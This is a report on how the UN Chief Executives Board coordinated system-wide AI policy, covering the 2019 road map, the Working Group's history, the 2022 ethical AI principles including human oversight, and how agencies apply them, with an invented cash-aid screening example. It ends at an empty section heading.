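# The UN Chief Executives Board and the UN system's AI principles

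## How UN organizations agree on a common AI policy

The United Nations System Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB, or "the Board") brings together the heads of UN organizations to settle matters that concern them all. It is chaired by the UN Secretary-General. Artificial intelligence (AI) has been on its agenda since 2017, and the Board has endorsed three texts on the subject: a road map for helping developing countries build AI skills (2019), ten principles for the UN's own use of AI (2022), and a White Paper on what existing UN institutions could contribute to AI governance (2024). None of the three binds governments or AI companies, and they have less force within the UN than the word "endorsed" suggests.

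### Why the UN system needs a coordinating board

The UN system consists of the UN itself, its funds and programmes, and the specialized agencies. The funds and programmes, such as the children's fund UNICEF, belong to the UN and report to its General Assembly. The specialized agencies are separate organizations with their own founding treaties. Two of them matter most for AI: UNESCO, which works on education, science and culture, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates radio frequencies and technical standards. Each agency has its own budget, and its head answers to its own member states and governing body, so the UN Secretary-General cannot give orders to the head of ITU. Under the UN Charter, the Economic and Social Council, a body of 54 states, may coordinate the agencies' work, but only by consulting them and making recommendations.

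AI falls within the remit of many of these organizations. When their representatives discussed it in Vienna in October 2025, they named climate data, humanitarian coordination, intellectual property and space governance among the fields where it is relevant to their mandates, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fiftieth session* (2025). Without coordination, each organization would write its own staff rules and give governments its own advice, and a ministry could easily hear two different UN positions on the same question.

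The Chief Executives Board coordinates the work of UN organizations. It dates from 1946, when the Economic and Social Council asked for a standing committee of the agencies' heads, and it took its present name and structure around 2001. Its members are the heads of about thirty organizations, including the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. It holds two regular sessions a year.

Two committees of senior officials, one level below the Board, do most of the work. The High-level Committee on Programmes (the Programmes Committee) prepares common positions on substantive subjects such as climate change, organized crime or AI. The High-level Committee on Management (the Management Committee) deals with how UN organizations run their personnel, procurement, security and information technology. Both committees deal with AI. ITU's *Collaboration with the United Nations System* (2026)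 reports that the UN's network of personnel managers discussed in October 2025 how AI might make their work more efficient, which is a management matter. But the division between the committees is not strict. The ten principles of 2022 came out of the Programmes Committee, although they concern the UN's internal use of AI.

### From request to endorsement

UN organizations develop a common text in the same stages whatever its subject, and a recent one on organized crime shows these stages more clearly than the AI texts do. It began when the Board, at its first session of 2024, asked the UN Office on Drugs and Crime to work out how UN organizations could tackle transnational organized crime together. That October, the Programmes Committee approved terms of reference for a temporary task team, which 23 organizations joined.

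Drafting and consultation took the next year. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-ninth session* (2025) describes progress halfway through. The team had surveyed organizations about their existing work and received 25 responses, assembled a group of outside experts, and held the first of three regional meetings, in Quito, with more than 50 participants. The outline of the text and its conceptual framework were both late. At the session, the Committee's members said what they wanted in the document, and the chair added an online meeting in June so that they could comment on the outline before anyone wrote the full draft.

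The Committee considered the draft for approval in October 2025 but did not vote on it. The acting chair concluded from the discussion that members were ready to approve the text once the team had worked in their final comments, and the Committee sent it to the Board for endorsement.

A request can also start lower down, as when the Programmes Committee itself chose demographic change as a topic in late 2024. It discussed a paper on the topic in April 2025, set up a task team in June and approved a set of "common messages" in October, with contributions from 18 organizations. Agreeing on these messages was quick, and easier than agreeing on the fuller "common approach", which was due for approval in March 2026. According to ITU, the Committee only gave guidance on a draft at that session and postponed the decision to the next one.

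The procedure gives every interested organization several chances to object to a text before the heads see it, so the heads are unlikely to reject it. This probably also explains why such texts tend to be general, since an agency's own representative can object to any sentence that would force the agency to change its practice.

### What endorsement obliges an organization to do

When the heads of the organizations endorse a text, they agree to support it but take on no legal duty. The Board has no power over an agency's rules or budget. In its annual report for 2025, the UN Chief Executives Board (2026) states that its activities "conform to intergovernmental mandates", meaning what member states have already decided. A Board text cannot give ITU a task that ITU's members have not given it. The head of each organization has to issue an internal policy to make the text a rule for staff, and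 the governing body has to agree if this requires new money or a new mandate. The Board does not penalize an organization that does nothing.

The Programmes Committee's work on other subjects shows the limits of its authority. On organized crime, it approved the common approach but only "took note" of the six joint actions for carrying it out, which a body outside the Committee will oversee. When members approved common messages for the UN climate conferences, the chair invited them to use these alongside messages specific to their own mandates. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-eighth session* (2024) records that, before a discussion of people displaced within their own countries, the chair acknowledged that the Committee had no authority over many of the mechanisms named in the draft.

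Endorsement gives staff who want their organization to act a text they can cite that their own chief has accepted. It also lets UN officials in different capitals give governments the same account. A non-binding text can also reach governments more directly. In 2022 the Programmes Committee approved a paper on measuring progress by more than gross domestic product. The Secretary-General drew on it for a policy brief, and in September 2024 member states asked for an independent expert group on the subject. In 2025 an official from the Secretary-General's office told the Committee that the group's efforts were deeply rooted in the Committee's work, although she was praising the Committee to its own members and states had other reasons to take up the idea.

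### The 2019 road map

The UN Chief Executives Board took up AI in November 2017 and produced its first common text on it in 2019, *A United Nations system-wide strategic approach and road map*. The Programmes Committee had guided the work since its thirty-fourth session and approved the text at its thirty-seventh. The text is an internal plan for how UN organizations should support "capacity development" in AI, meaning the skills, institutions and infrastructure a country needs to use and regulate the technology. It gives priority to developing countries, and within them to the "bottom billion", the poorest billion people in the world. It also committed the organizations to share knowledge with one another and to promote the ethical development of AI.

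There is little evidence that UN organizations carried out the road map. They have certainly trained people in AI since 2019. UNESCO alone reports that its programme on AI and the rule of law has reached judges, prosecutors and other judicial staff in over 165 countries. But UNESCO attributes that programme to its own Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in 2021, and it might well have run the programme without the road map. The number of AI projects that UN organizations report to ITU grew from 406 in 2023 to 729 in 2024, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025). It is also unclear whether the road map contributed to that growth, some of which may reflect better reporting.

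The Programmes Committee's later discussions suggest that the 2019 road map had fallen out of use. In October 2024, five years after the Board endorsed it, members said it was important to develop a road map for capacity-building that would identify target audiences and consider budgets. The chair reminded them of the existing one and suggested "possibly revisiting" it, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's record. Nobody at that session, or in the AI discussions at the next two, reported on what organizations had done under the 2019 plan.

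### The Working Group and its end

In October 2020 the Programmes Committee created the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (the Working Group), with UNESCO and ITU as co-leads. Its terms of reference followed in March 2021. The UN Chief Executives Board's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)* lists four tasks: exchange information within the UN system, strengthen the system's internal capacity, complement existing efforts, and help organizations cooperate when they build AI capacity in member states. Only the last task involves governments, and the question of how far a group under an internal committee should deal with them came up again later.

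The Working Group drafted the 2022 principles and then the White Paper, which the Programmes Committee approved in March 2024. At that session the Committee asked for a proposal on next steps. UNESCO and ITU, the group's co-leads, presented a broad one in Madrid in October 2024 that included more capacity-building, links with other coordinating bodies, a shared "toolbox" of AI resources, and in-house AI expertise. Members supported the group but wanted fewer activities, all achievable within a year. Some suggested leaving operational work and dealings with member states to bodies with a mandate for them. The Committee extended the group for 12 months and asked the co-leads to revise the proposal. It approved the new version in March 2025, after two rounds of consultation and five months into the extension.

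In September 2024, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. Among other things, it proposed an office to coordinate digital matters across the UN system. That office is now the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Secretary-General directs it because it is part of the UN Secretariat, unlike ITU and UNESCO. The Office and ITU co-chair a new Working Group on Digital Technologies, which follows up on the Compact.

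During consultations on the revised plan, the Secretary-General, as chair of the Board, advised that it would be logical to work through these new bodies, since the AI group was temporary and internal in focus. In April 2025 the Committee's chair relayed this advice to members and said the group's mandate would therefore end that autumn. Coordination on AI would continue outside the Committee, chiefly in an AI subgroup of the Working Group on Digital Technologies. When the group presented its final report in October, the acting chair of the session repeated the reasoning, saying that the Committee's subsidiary bodies were time-bound and existed for coordination within the UN.

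UNESCO and ITU, the Working Group's co-leads, accepted that it should leave the Committee, but they proposed making it a stand-alone mechanism with new terms of reference rather than dissolving it into the new structure. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's summary, they argued that UN organizations still had to act coherently on AI and that member states had given them new work. In August 2025 the General Assembly had set up an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. In the same resolution (79/325), it listed the Working Group among the resources that the Secretary-General should draw on to support both.

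If the Committee's groups are internal and the Working Group was taking on tasks for intergovernmental bodies, the Working Group no longer belonged in the Committee, and both sides could agree on that. They disagreed over what should replace it. That choice also decided who would lead, though nobody states this bluntly in the Committee's records. ITU and UNESCO share the lead of the AI subgroup with an office of the Secretariat, but they would remain the only leads of a stand-alone group.

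Members gave the proposal "strong support" in discussion, but in its formal decision the Committee only expressed its appreciation, took note of the final report and ended the mandate. It did not establish a successor, and the acting chair wished the co-leads "success in their future coordination efforts".

### The Working Group outside the Committee

The group continued under the same name. By December 2025, ITU was describing it as a "stable institutional coordination mechanism", with ITU and UNESCO as its co-chairs and joint secretariat. ITU said then that the group had more than 50 UN entities as members. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (March 2026) gives the number as more than 60.

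The formal basis of the current UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI is not fully settled. In October 2025 its co-leads, ITU and UNESCO, promised to consult members on new terms of reference, but they do not appear to have published any. ITU's short description of the group, *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, repeats the four functions from March 2021 almost word for word. The old group reported to the Programmes Committee, but ITU does not name a body to which the new one routinely reports. Instead, it notes that member states have acknowledged the group's work in resolutions of the General Assembly and of ITU conferences, and in a decision of UNESCO's executive board.

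The AI subgroup that the Secretary-General preferred also exists, as one of five under the Working Group on Digital Technologies. ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies lead the subgroup, which follows up on what the Global Digital Compact says about AI. According to ITU, the subgroup and the Working Group now hold regular joint meetings so that comments from across the UN system reach the processes the Compact started. As a compromise, both structures survive with largely the same leadership. ITU is also the permanent secretariat of a third body, the UN Group on the Information Society, which coordinates digital matters in general. Joint meetings reduce the risk that these groups duplicate one another's work, but three groups is a lot for a system whose members spent much of 2025 discussing budget cuts.

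The Office's role is clearest in the scientific panel and the global dialogue, both created by the General Assembly. It coordinates the panel's secretariat, with support from ITU, UNESCO and the Secretary-General's executive office. ITU and UNESCO coordinate the dialogue, which held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, and the Office supports them. ITU used the Working Group to consult UN organizations on the dialogue and to coordinate across the UN system during the panel's selection.

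The Working Group was given another task two months after it left the Committee. In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), states concluded a twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on access to digital technology that began in the early 2000s. They asked the Working Group to map the UN's existing AI capacity-building, identify gaps and address them, including through research programmes and a fellowship for government officials. During the negotiations, some states had worried that this would duplicate existing work, according to *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, a report from CADE, a civil-society project on digital governance. Global Partners Digital (2025), an organization that works on human rights in digital policy, reports that the G77, the main bloc of developing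 countries, wanted stronger commitments on capacity-building and technology transfer, while the European Union and others wanted to stay close to the Compact. Giving the fellowship to an existing group, which would report on its mapping to the global dialogue, satisfied the European Union's side more than the G77.

This request suggests that the road map was not in use. If UN organizations had been following a common plan for AI capacity-building since 2019, someone should have been able to produce it.

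The first version, now online on a platform that ITU hosts, is a catalogue of programmes. The entry closest to what states asked for is a funded fellowship for public-sector professionals. Others include a six-month UNESCO programme for officials from Africa and small island states, and a fellowship for women diplomats who work on arms control. Some entries fit only loosely, such as a youth programme on intercultural dialogue whose 2026 theme mentions AI, or a police training project in Mongolia whose workshops ended in June 2024. A government official could use the list to find a course, but it does not show which countries or skills the UN is failing to reach.

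The Programmes Committee seems to have left AI to these other bodies. ITU's summary of the Committee's March 2026 session covers demographic change, disability inclusion and a new "strategic intelligence exchange" among members, which will become a standing item, but mentions no discussion of AI. Members could raise the subject again informally in the exchange. It is not yet clear whether they did so in autumn 2026, because the Committee's reports come out six weeks to three months after a session.

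## What the ten principles of 2022 require

UN officials adapted the 2022 Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in the United Nations System ("the Principles") from a longer text that governments had already adopted. Some of the changes matter a good deal in practice.

### How UNESCO's text became the UN's

The longer text is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. It is non-binding and mainly concerns what governments should do through their laws and policies. UNESCO's expert group published a first version in May 2020, and that July the Programmes Committee approved a joint UN contribution to the group's work, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the UN Chief Executives Board's overview of its activities on the subject.

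The UN Secretariat's technology office wanted principles for the UN itself before UNESCO had finished. Lambert Hogenhout, who worked there, argued for them in *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021). The Secretariat already ran a staff chatbot called Alba, and he expected many more such uses. By then, dozens of governments, companies and research groups had published AI principles. A 2020 review he cited found accountability, privacy and fairness in about 80% of them, but no principle in all of them. He thought the UN still had to write its own, starting from the UN Charter and human rights treaties, because it serves people everywhere. He also thought the UN would find the principles easier to keep than companies do, since it has no commercial interests to weigh against them.

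UNESCO and the technology office led the drafting within the Working Group. On 28 July 2022 Hogenhout and Clare Stark of UNESCO presented the draft to the Programmes Committee at an online meeting. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2022) records that members approved it that day, subject to their comments. The Board endorsed the final version in September. Its members did so electronically rather than at a session, according to the Board's *Summary of Deliberations* (2023).

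UNESCO's text and the UN's both have ten principles, but the two lists differ:

| UNESCO Recommendation | UN Principles | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality and do no harm | Do no harm; Defined purpose, necessity and proportionality | Split in two |
| Safety and security | Safety and security | Same heading |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Fairness and non-discrimination | Same heading |
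| Sustainability | Sustainability | Same heading |
| Right to privacy, and data protection | Right to privacy, data protection and data governance | Data governance added |
| Human oversight and determination | Human autonomy and oversight | Reworded |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Same heading |
| Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility and accountability | Same heading |
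| Awareness and literacy | None | Dropped |
| Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration | Inclusion and participation | Replaced by a narrower principle |

The principle on awareness and literacy dealt with educating the public, so its omission matters little in a text about the UN's own systems. Some cuts within the other principles are more serious. UNESCO's text rules out AI for social scoring (rating people on their general behaviour) and for mass surveillance, but the Principles contain no such ban. They also omit UNESCO's call for an "effective remedy" for people whom a biased algorithm has treated unfairly, and for a designated member of staff who can review and correct a decision. Leaving out the ban can be defended, since other principles already exclude most of what it covers, but the missing remedy is harder to defend because UN organizations decide who receives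 food, cash or a job.

### Which systems the Principles cover

The Principles follow UNESCO in not fixing a single definition of AI, on the grounds that technical change would make it outdated. UNESCO describes AI systems as those that process data in a way that "resembles intelligent behaviour", typically with some element of reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. This covers machine learning as well as older techniques such as search and optimization. Programmes Committee members discussed the definition in July 2022, but borderline cases remain. Suppose an agency ranks families by poverty with a points formula that its staff wrote by hand. The formula makes a prediction but does not learn, and UNESCO's description includes "a capacity to learn". The agency could therefore argue that the Principles do not apply, even if the formula makes the same mistakes as a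 trained model.

An organization has to follow the Principles throughout a system's life cycle, from research and design through procurement, use and maintenance to shutdown. UNESCO's list of stages doesn't include procurement. The addition is important because the Working Group's co-leads told the Committee that outside developers had built most of the AI that UN organizations use. An agency therefore has to consider the Principles before it signs a contract, while it can still ask the supplier for evidence or decline to buy the system.

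The Principles apply only to the UN's own use of AI. In November 2026 the Secretary-General told the Security Council that humans "must always retain control over life-and-death decisions", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Principles contain a similar rule, but he was appealing to states about warfare. A company that sells AI to a UN agency would have to meet the Principles only if the agency wrote them into the contract.

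### Justifying the use of AI

The Principles use "should" in nearly every sentence and "must" only for privacy and parts of human oversight. Since the text is non-binding, the difference is one of emphasis, but an organization that turns the Principles into staff rules has less excuse for weakening a "must" than a "should".

The principle of defined purpose, necessity and proportionality applies first, because it can rule out a project. An organization should be able to justify both using AI at all and the method it has chosen. It needs a legitimate aim within its own mandate, and the system should not go further than that aim requires. If a simpler method or one that uses less personal data would work as well, the organization should use it. The reference to mandates is the UN's own addition. It would make it harder, for instance, for a refugee agency to justify a system whose real use was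 to help a government police its border.

UNESCO's version also says the method should rest on "rigorous scientific foundations", a test the UN drafters left out. Hogenhout's paper mentions a school in Hong Kong that used AI to read children's emotions from their faces, and such software might well fail that test. Under the Principles, an organization would have to reject it as inappropriate or disproportionate, and those judgments are easier to dispute.

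Under "do no harm", organizations should not use AI in ways that cause or worsen harm to individuals or groups, including harm to their social, economic, political or natural surroundings. They should also monitor a system's intended and unintended effects. The wording on harm is absolute, and few large systems could meet it literally, since a model that sorts thousands of people will harm some of them. Under the safety and security principle, which is more realistic, organizations should identify risks throughout a system's life cycle, prevent harm where possible and otherwise limit it.

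The principles on fairness and sustainability are framed as aims. Organizations "should aim" to promote fairness, which means sharing benefits, risks and costs justly and preventing bias, but the text includes no measure of fairness and no limit on how much worse a system may work for one group than for another. It also omits what rich countries owe to poor ones, which is the subject of much of UNESCO's fairness principle. Any use of AI should "aim to promote" environmental, economic and social sustainability, but here organizations also have a definite task. They should keep assessing a system's impact and act on adverse effects, including those on future generations.

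The privacy principle is firmer and requires organizations to respect people's privacy and their rights over their own data, in line with the data protection principles that the UN system already had. "Data governance" in the heading extends this to data quality, which Hogenhout had pressed for because flaws in the data reappear in the model. Under the principle of inclusion and participation, an organization should consult the people a system will affect when defining the system's purpose and looking for risks, but it does not need their consent.

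### Human oversight

In Diplo's *Ethics and AI*, Petru Dumitriu, a former UN inspector, singled out three of the Principles as different from UNESCO's in wording and content: do no harm, sustainability, and human autonomy and oversight. The differences on sustainability are slight, but the UN text clearly goes further on oversight.

Staff must be able to oversee an AI system's overall activity, decide when and how to use it in a given situation, and override its decisions. As a rule, life-and-death decisions and others that affect people's fundamental human rights "must not be ceded to AI systems". UNESCO's equivalent sentence uses "should" instead of "must" and mentions only life and death. Elsewhere, UNESCO calls for a final human decision wherever the effects would be hard to reverse, but this covers fewer decisions than a rule for all those that affect fundamental rights.

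For most UN organizations, the extension to human rights will matter more than the rule on life and death. Few of them make decisions that directly kill or save someone, such as choosing which patients to evacuate from a war zone, but many make decisions that affect the right to food, health or asylum.

The rule has two weak points. "As a rule" allows exceptions, but the principles do not state what would justify one or who could grant it. The reason given for the ban is that such decisions "require human intervention", but the principles do not define intervention. It could mean that a person must consider and decide each case, or only that someone can step in after the system has decided. The ban on ceding decisions favours the stricter reading, but an organization short of staff has a reason to prefer the looser one.

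### Explanation and accountability

Organizations should be open about the AI they use and able to trace how a system reached a decision. When AI informs a decision that may affect someone's rights, services or benefits, the organization should tell that person and explain the reasons and logic behind the decision in terms they can understand. This applies even if an official made the final decision.

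Hogenhout distinguishes between explaining how a model works as a whole, which an auditor needs, and explaining how it reached a particular decision, which a rejected applicant needs. Some models are so complex that even their developers cannot confidently explain either. Committee members raised this "black-box" problem in July 2022. The principle gives an organization grounds for choosing a simpler model, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

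To be accountable, an organization should have impact assessments, audits, due diligence and protection for whistle-blowers. It should assign responsibility for decisions that rely on AI to people or legal entities, not to the software. It should also investigate harm and respond appropriately, but the principles let the organization choose the response. This discretion matters more at the UN than in a government department because UN organizations are generally immune from lawsuits in national courts, so someone harmed by an agency's model usually depends on the agency's own procedures.

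### An invented example: screening households for cash aid

The following case is invented. An agency has applications for cash aid from 20,000 households, of which 12,000 are eligible. It uses a model that estimates poverty partly from mobile phone records. Some households have no such records, and the model makes more mistakes about them:

| Eligible households | Number | Wrongly rejected | Error rate |
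|---|---|---|---|
| With phone records | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |
| Without phone records | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| All | 12,000 | 600 | 5% |

The model also correctly rejects 7,400 of the 8,000 ineligible households, bringing total rejections to 8,000. The other 600 ineligible households receive aid. The agency therefore pays 12,000 households, the same number that qualify, so nobody looking only at the budget would notice a problem. The agency would find the errors only by checking a sample of cases, as it should under the duty to monitor for harm.

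Under the principle of necessity and proportionality, whether 600 errors are acceptable depends on the alternative. If caseworkers who visited every household would wrongly reject 3% of the eligible ones, or 360, the agency could hardly defend the model on accuracy. If they would reject 8%, or 960, giving up the model would do more harm than keeping it. The model might also be much faster, which matters after an earthquake. The Principles give no guidance on how many errors are acceptable in exchange for finishing a week sooner.

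Under the fairness principle, the agency should look for differences between groups that the 5% average hides. Households without phone records are a sixth of the eligible group but a third of those wrongly rejected. If the agency stopped using phone records and the error rate rose to 10% for everyone, the two groups would be treated equally, but 1,200 eligible households would lose their aid instead of 600. That would be fairer by one common measure but plainly more harmful. The agency could instead collect other information about the households without phones, but this would reduce their privacy. UNESCO acknowledges that its principles can conflict and recommends weighing them case by case, with proportionality as a guide. The agency would have to do the same, because the Principles do not rank fairness, harm and privacy.

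On a strict reading, the human oversight principle requires a person to decide each refusal, because refusing cash to a family that cannot buy food very likely affects its fundamental rights. The agency does not know which 600 of the 8,000 rejections are wrong, so it would have to check them all. At ten minutes each, that would take about 1,333 hours, or 33 weeks of full-time work for one person. Even if the reviewers caught every mistake, finding each one would take more than two hours of staff time. They would probably miss some, since a reviewer who sees only the model's data would lack the same phone records that the model lacked. Checking only the rejected households without phone records would take less time, but it could find at most 200 of the 600 errors. The UN has no profits to protect, as Hogenhout says, but an agency with a fixed budget may still have to choose between paying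 reviewers and giving more cash to families.

The agency should tell all 20,000 households that a model played a part in the decision, since it affects their benefits whether they are accepted or not. Rejected households also need a reason they can act on. A family that learns the agency had no phone records for it can offer other proof of its income, but one told only that its score was too low doesn't know what to provide. However, revealing more about what raises a score makes it easier for ineligible households to present themselves as poor. UNESCO allows limits on transparency where it conflicts with privacy, safety or security, but a rejected family still needs enough detail to contest the result.

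If the family does prove the mistake, the agency should investigate and put things right. It should already have named someone responsible for the model's decisions, and it should find out whether other households without phone records lost out in the same way. The agency decides what the family gets. It might start payments from that month or also pay for the months the family missed, and it could defend either as an appropriate response under the Principles.

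## Applying the principles and checking that they are followed

An organization that wants to follow the Principles needs rules for its staff, a way to assess an AI system before using it, trained people and some experience from pilot projects. UN organizations have run many courses and pilots, and since 2024 they have had a template for an AI policy. They have made less progress on common methods for assessing risk, and nobody outside an organization routinely checks whether it follows the Principles.

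### The Management Committee's task force

The Programmes Committee and the Management Committee discussed AI together in October 2023, eleven months after the launch of ChatGPT, and set up a task force under the Management Committee. In the task force's terms of reference, the UN Chief Executives Board (2024) asked for a model policy consistent with the Principles and for ways to share knowledge and technical capacity. One subgroup worked on the policy, which became the Model Policy Framework. The other, led by the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) and the World Food Programme (WFP), wrote the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024).

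That report closes with a long list of work still to do. Set against what already existed, it gives a fair picture of the position in December 2024:

| Need | Already available | What the task force still wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | The Model Policy Framework | Guidelines on using outside suppliers' models and on developing the UN's own |
| Ethical assessment | UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, aimed mainly at users outside the UN | A demonstration that such tools suit the UN's internal systems |
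| Risk management | A checklist for commercial products, written by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | A common framework, with baseline assessments of widely used products |
| Training | Courses from many separate organizations | Shared basic materials on issues specific to the UN |
| Pilot projects | Several hundred projects | A way to track what the chosen projects achieved |

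The gap on suppliers is serious. Of the 173 projects in the report that named their technology, 64 mentioned Microsoft's Azure cloud service, 30 mentioned OpenAI and 30 mentioned Google. The task force wanted UN organizations to bargain jointly with such companies, which would also make it easier to demand evidence about bias or training data. The Working Group planned guidelines on procuring AI but may not have finished them before its mandate ended in October 2025.

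Training has improved since then. *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises* (Smith, 2026) reports that the UN International Computing Centre, which provides IT services to UN organizations, opened an AI hub in 2025. The hub offers job-specific courses and "sandboxes", closed environments where teams can try out models.

### What the 2024 report found

For its operational report, the task force held six working meetings and more than 20 consultation calls, received written comments from over 30 UN entities (organizations or parts of them), and drew on earlier surveys and catalogues. It did not carry out a survey of its own, so the report has no number of respondents. The entities it called had volunteered or been suggested by members, so the report probably reflects organizations already active in AI more than the rest.

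The task force used these sources to compile a catalogue of 716 projects at more than 50 entities. Only about half, 363, were applications of AI, and the rest were activities such as studies, courses and working groups. Of the applications, 239 served programme work in fields such as climate or nutrition, and 124 served internal functions such as personnel and finance. Nearly half processed text. Generative AI featured in 244 of the 716 projects, including 64 chatbots, and many of these were still pilots.

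The UN Chief Executives Board does not say how many organizations have an AI policy. The catalogue includes 43 "strategies, standards, policies, principles", but some of these are advice for others, such as UNESCO's guidance for education ministries. Some of the report's figures also conflict. The report classes 174 of the 353 activities as mainly external, but on the next page it counts 206 external-facing projects, or 71%. That percentage implies a total of about 290, so the second set of figures may come from an earlier version of the catalogue.

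The report has no statistics on obstacles, but it lists recurring complaints about poor data, cost, and staff who do not accept the tools. When six organizations compared their experience with commercial AI office assistants, they worried about confidential information, unreliable results and who owns the code an assistant writes. The uneven availability of models across languages also makes it harder to treat people equally. In August 2024 Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had 73,716 models for English and 2,035 for Arabic, although both are official UN languages.

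### From the template to an organization's own policy

The Model Policy Framework is not binding until the head of an organization issues a policy based on it. Nandini Parashar, of the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India, counts it among the most important documents on the UN's use of AI and notes that it follows the structure of the Principles. The task force was told to describe methods to "evaluate, direct, and monitor" the use of AI. An organization still has to decide who is in charge, how to rank risks, what data a system may use, who approves the system and what happens when it fails. UN organizations have dealt with these questions in very different ways.

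UN organizations assign roles in AI governance differently. At the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the chief information officer chairs an internal AI group with members from several departments. The International Monetary Fund has a committee with three chairs from its main areas of work. The highly decentralized UN Development Programme (UNDP) told the task force that it prefers governance driven by values to governance driven by compliance. Under the Principles, a person or legal entity should answer for each decision, and setting up a committee does not settle who that is. A chief information officer can judge whether a model for screening cash-aid applicants is secure, but the head of the cash programme is better placed to answer for the families it wrongly rejects.

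Risk is harder to assess, because the tools in circulation mostly measure risk to the organization. WIPO's checklist has ten categories, most of them about data security and integration with other software. One covers ethics, including bias and explainability, but much of it concerns WIPO's reputation. Other UN organizations have asked WIPO for the checklist. It is useful for buying office software, but for a system that decides who gets food, it leaves out most of what the "do no harm" principle covers.

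PRISM is a questionnaire that UN technology staff adapted from the consulting firm Gartner for choosing between AI projects. It scores a project from 0 to 4 on seven criteria, such as efficiency, technical feasibility and "external readiness". A project gets 0 for external readiness if, for example, it "contravenes current legislation and/or accepted ethical practice". The UN Chief Executives Board does not explain how the tool combines the scores. If an organization simply added them, an unethical project with 0 for external readiness and 4 on the other six criteria would get 24 points and rank above a project with 3 on everything, which would get 21. This is not a serious fault in a tool meant for setting priorities, but an organization that also uses PRISM to approve projects should first reject any that score 0 for external readiness.

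UNICEF's approach is closer to the Principles because it starts from who could be harmed. In 2024 it was using AI for administration, planned to use it next in preparing and running programmes, and had put off any system for children themselves until it could test one thoroughly. The Principles did not require that order, so an organization with more sensitive work can evidently be stricter than they require.

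WIPO's checklist covers how much information a supplier collects, how long it keeps it and where it stores it. Answering these questions does not settle whether the organization should use the data at all. In its AI strategy for 2025–2027, WFP (2025) aims to make better use of its resources and respond faster in the field. It already works with a service that finds aid recipients' records using photographs, which WFP takes as standard practice. WFP's chief data officer told Smith that he saw promise in using AI to give people a more dignified experience when they arrive for help, and that the service frees money for other uses. These aims are legitimate, but under the principle of necessity, WFP should still ask whether a card or phone number would work as well. It also needs a procedure for people whom the software fails to recognize.

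Approval before deployment usually begins with a trial. UNDP teams build prototypes in about two weeks, then hand them over for development as formal technology projects. UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, had tried about 30 generative AI ideas by 2024 and had eight systems in regular use. UNDP also allows AI to inform decisions but not to make them. This rule is simpler than the human oversight principle and allows no exceptions, but an overworked official can still accept whatever the model outputs.

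The UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, runs the most demanding check in the 2024 report. Its Centre for Humanitarian Data runs a peer review for models that predict crises, much like an academic journal's. Reviewers look at a model's technical limits, the ethical concerns these raise and the people they affect. The review is close to an ethical assessment framework, but it covers only predictive models in humanitarian work.

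The International Labour Organization's training centre used the Principles, along with the UN's data protection principles, to design a chatbot that answers staff questions about the centre's internal rules. Its developers also consulted them when making decisions. The chatbot supplies the relevant passages and documents with each answer so that staff can check it, and the centre analysed six months of questions to find improvements. This is a sensible way to apply the transparency principle, but little was at stake, because staff who get a wrong answer can look up the rule. A rejected aid applicant has no such way to check a decision. The report has no comparable account of a system that affects aid.

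Compliance and complaints are the least developed part. The UN Chief Executives Board describes how eight organizations approach AI, and none of the descriptions mentions a procedure for outsiders who think an AI system has treated them wrongly. Such procedures may exist, since the descriptions are short and mostly about strategy. Each organization also has to decide what to do about staff who ignore its policy. ITU's chief information officer told Smith that controlling AI use is challenging and that employees will probably experiment even without institutional support. A rule that applies only to approved projects would not cover an official who pastes a refugee's file into a public chatbot.

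### What the project counts show

ITU collects descriptions of AI projects from UN organizations and publishes them in a report. The latest edition, *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), includes projects from 53 entities, up from 46 a year earlier according to ITU's *Year in review 2025* (2025). Six of the 53 had never contributed before, which probably explains part of the growth to 729 projects.

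ITU had probably also missed some older projects, since the task force reached its total of 716 in August 2024 by adding other catalogues to ITU's edition for 2023. The two lists may use different definitions of a project, and both include reports and courses as well as working systems, so neither shows how many AI systems are in use.

ITU, UNDP and UNESCO have since set up the UN AI Resource Hub, an online portal that builds on the report and partly provides the single catalogue the task force wanted. ITU said in December 2025 that the portal listed over 750 initiatives. A later presentation by ITU (2026) gives more than 785 activities from 55 entities. ITU does not appear to have published a 2026 edition of the report.

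The organizations describe their own projects, which makes failures hard to see. In the catalogue's edition for 2023, about 69% of projects were ongoing or in development and 22% were complete. Only just over 90% had a status listed, so hardly any can have been listed as abandoned. Yet the director of the UN International Computing Centre told Smith in January 2026 that "very few" of the UN's AI pilots come to fruition or achieve what their organizers expected. A failed pilot breaks none of the Principles, and a good reason to run a pilot is to find out early if something does not work. But an organization that leaves its abandoned pilots out of the catalogue is also unlikely to report that a working system discriminates.

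The Hub is still useful to outsiders because a journalist or a charity cannot ask about a system without knowing that it exists. But a project count does not include the other information they would need to check a system against the Principles: which decisions it affects, who is responsible for it, how often it is wrong and where people can complain.

### Monitoring and audits

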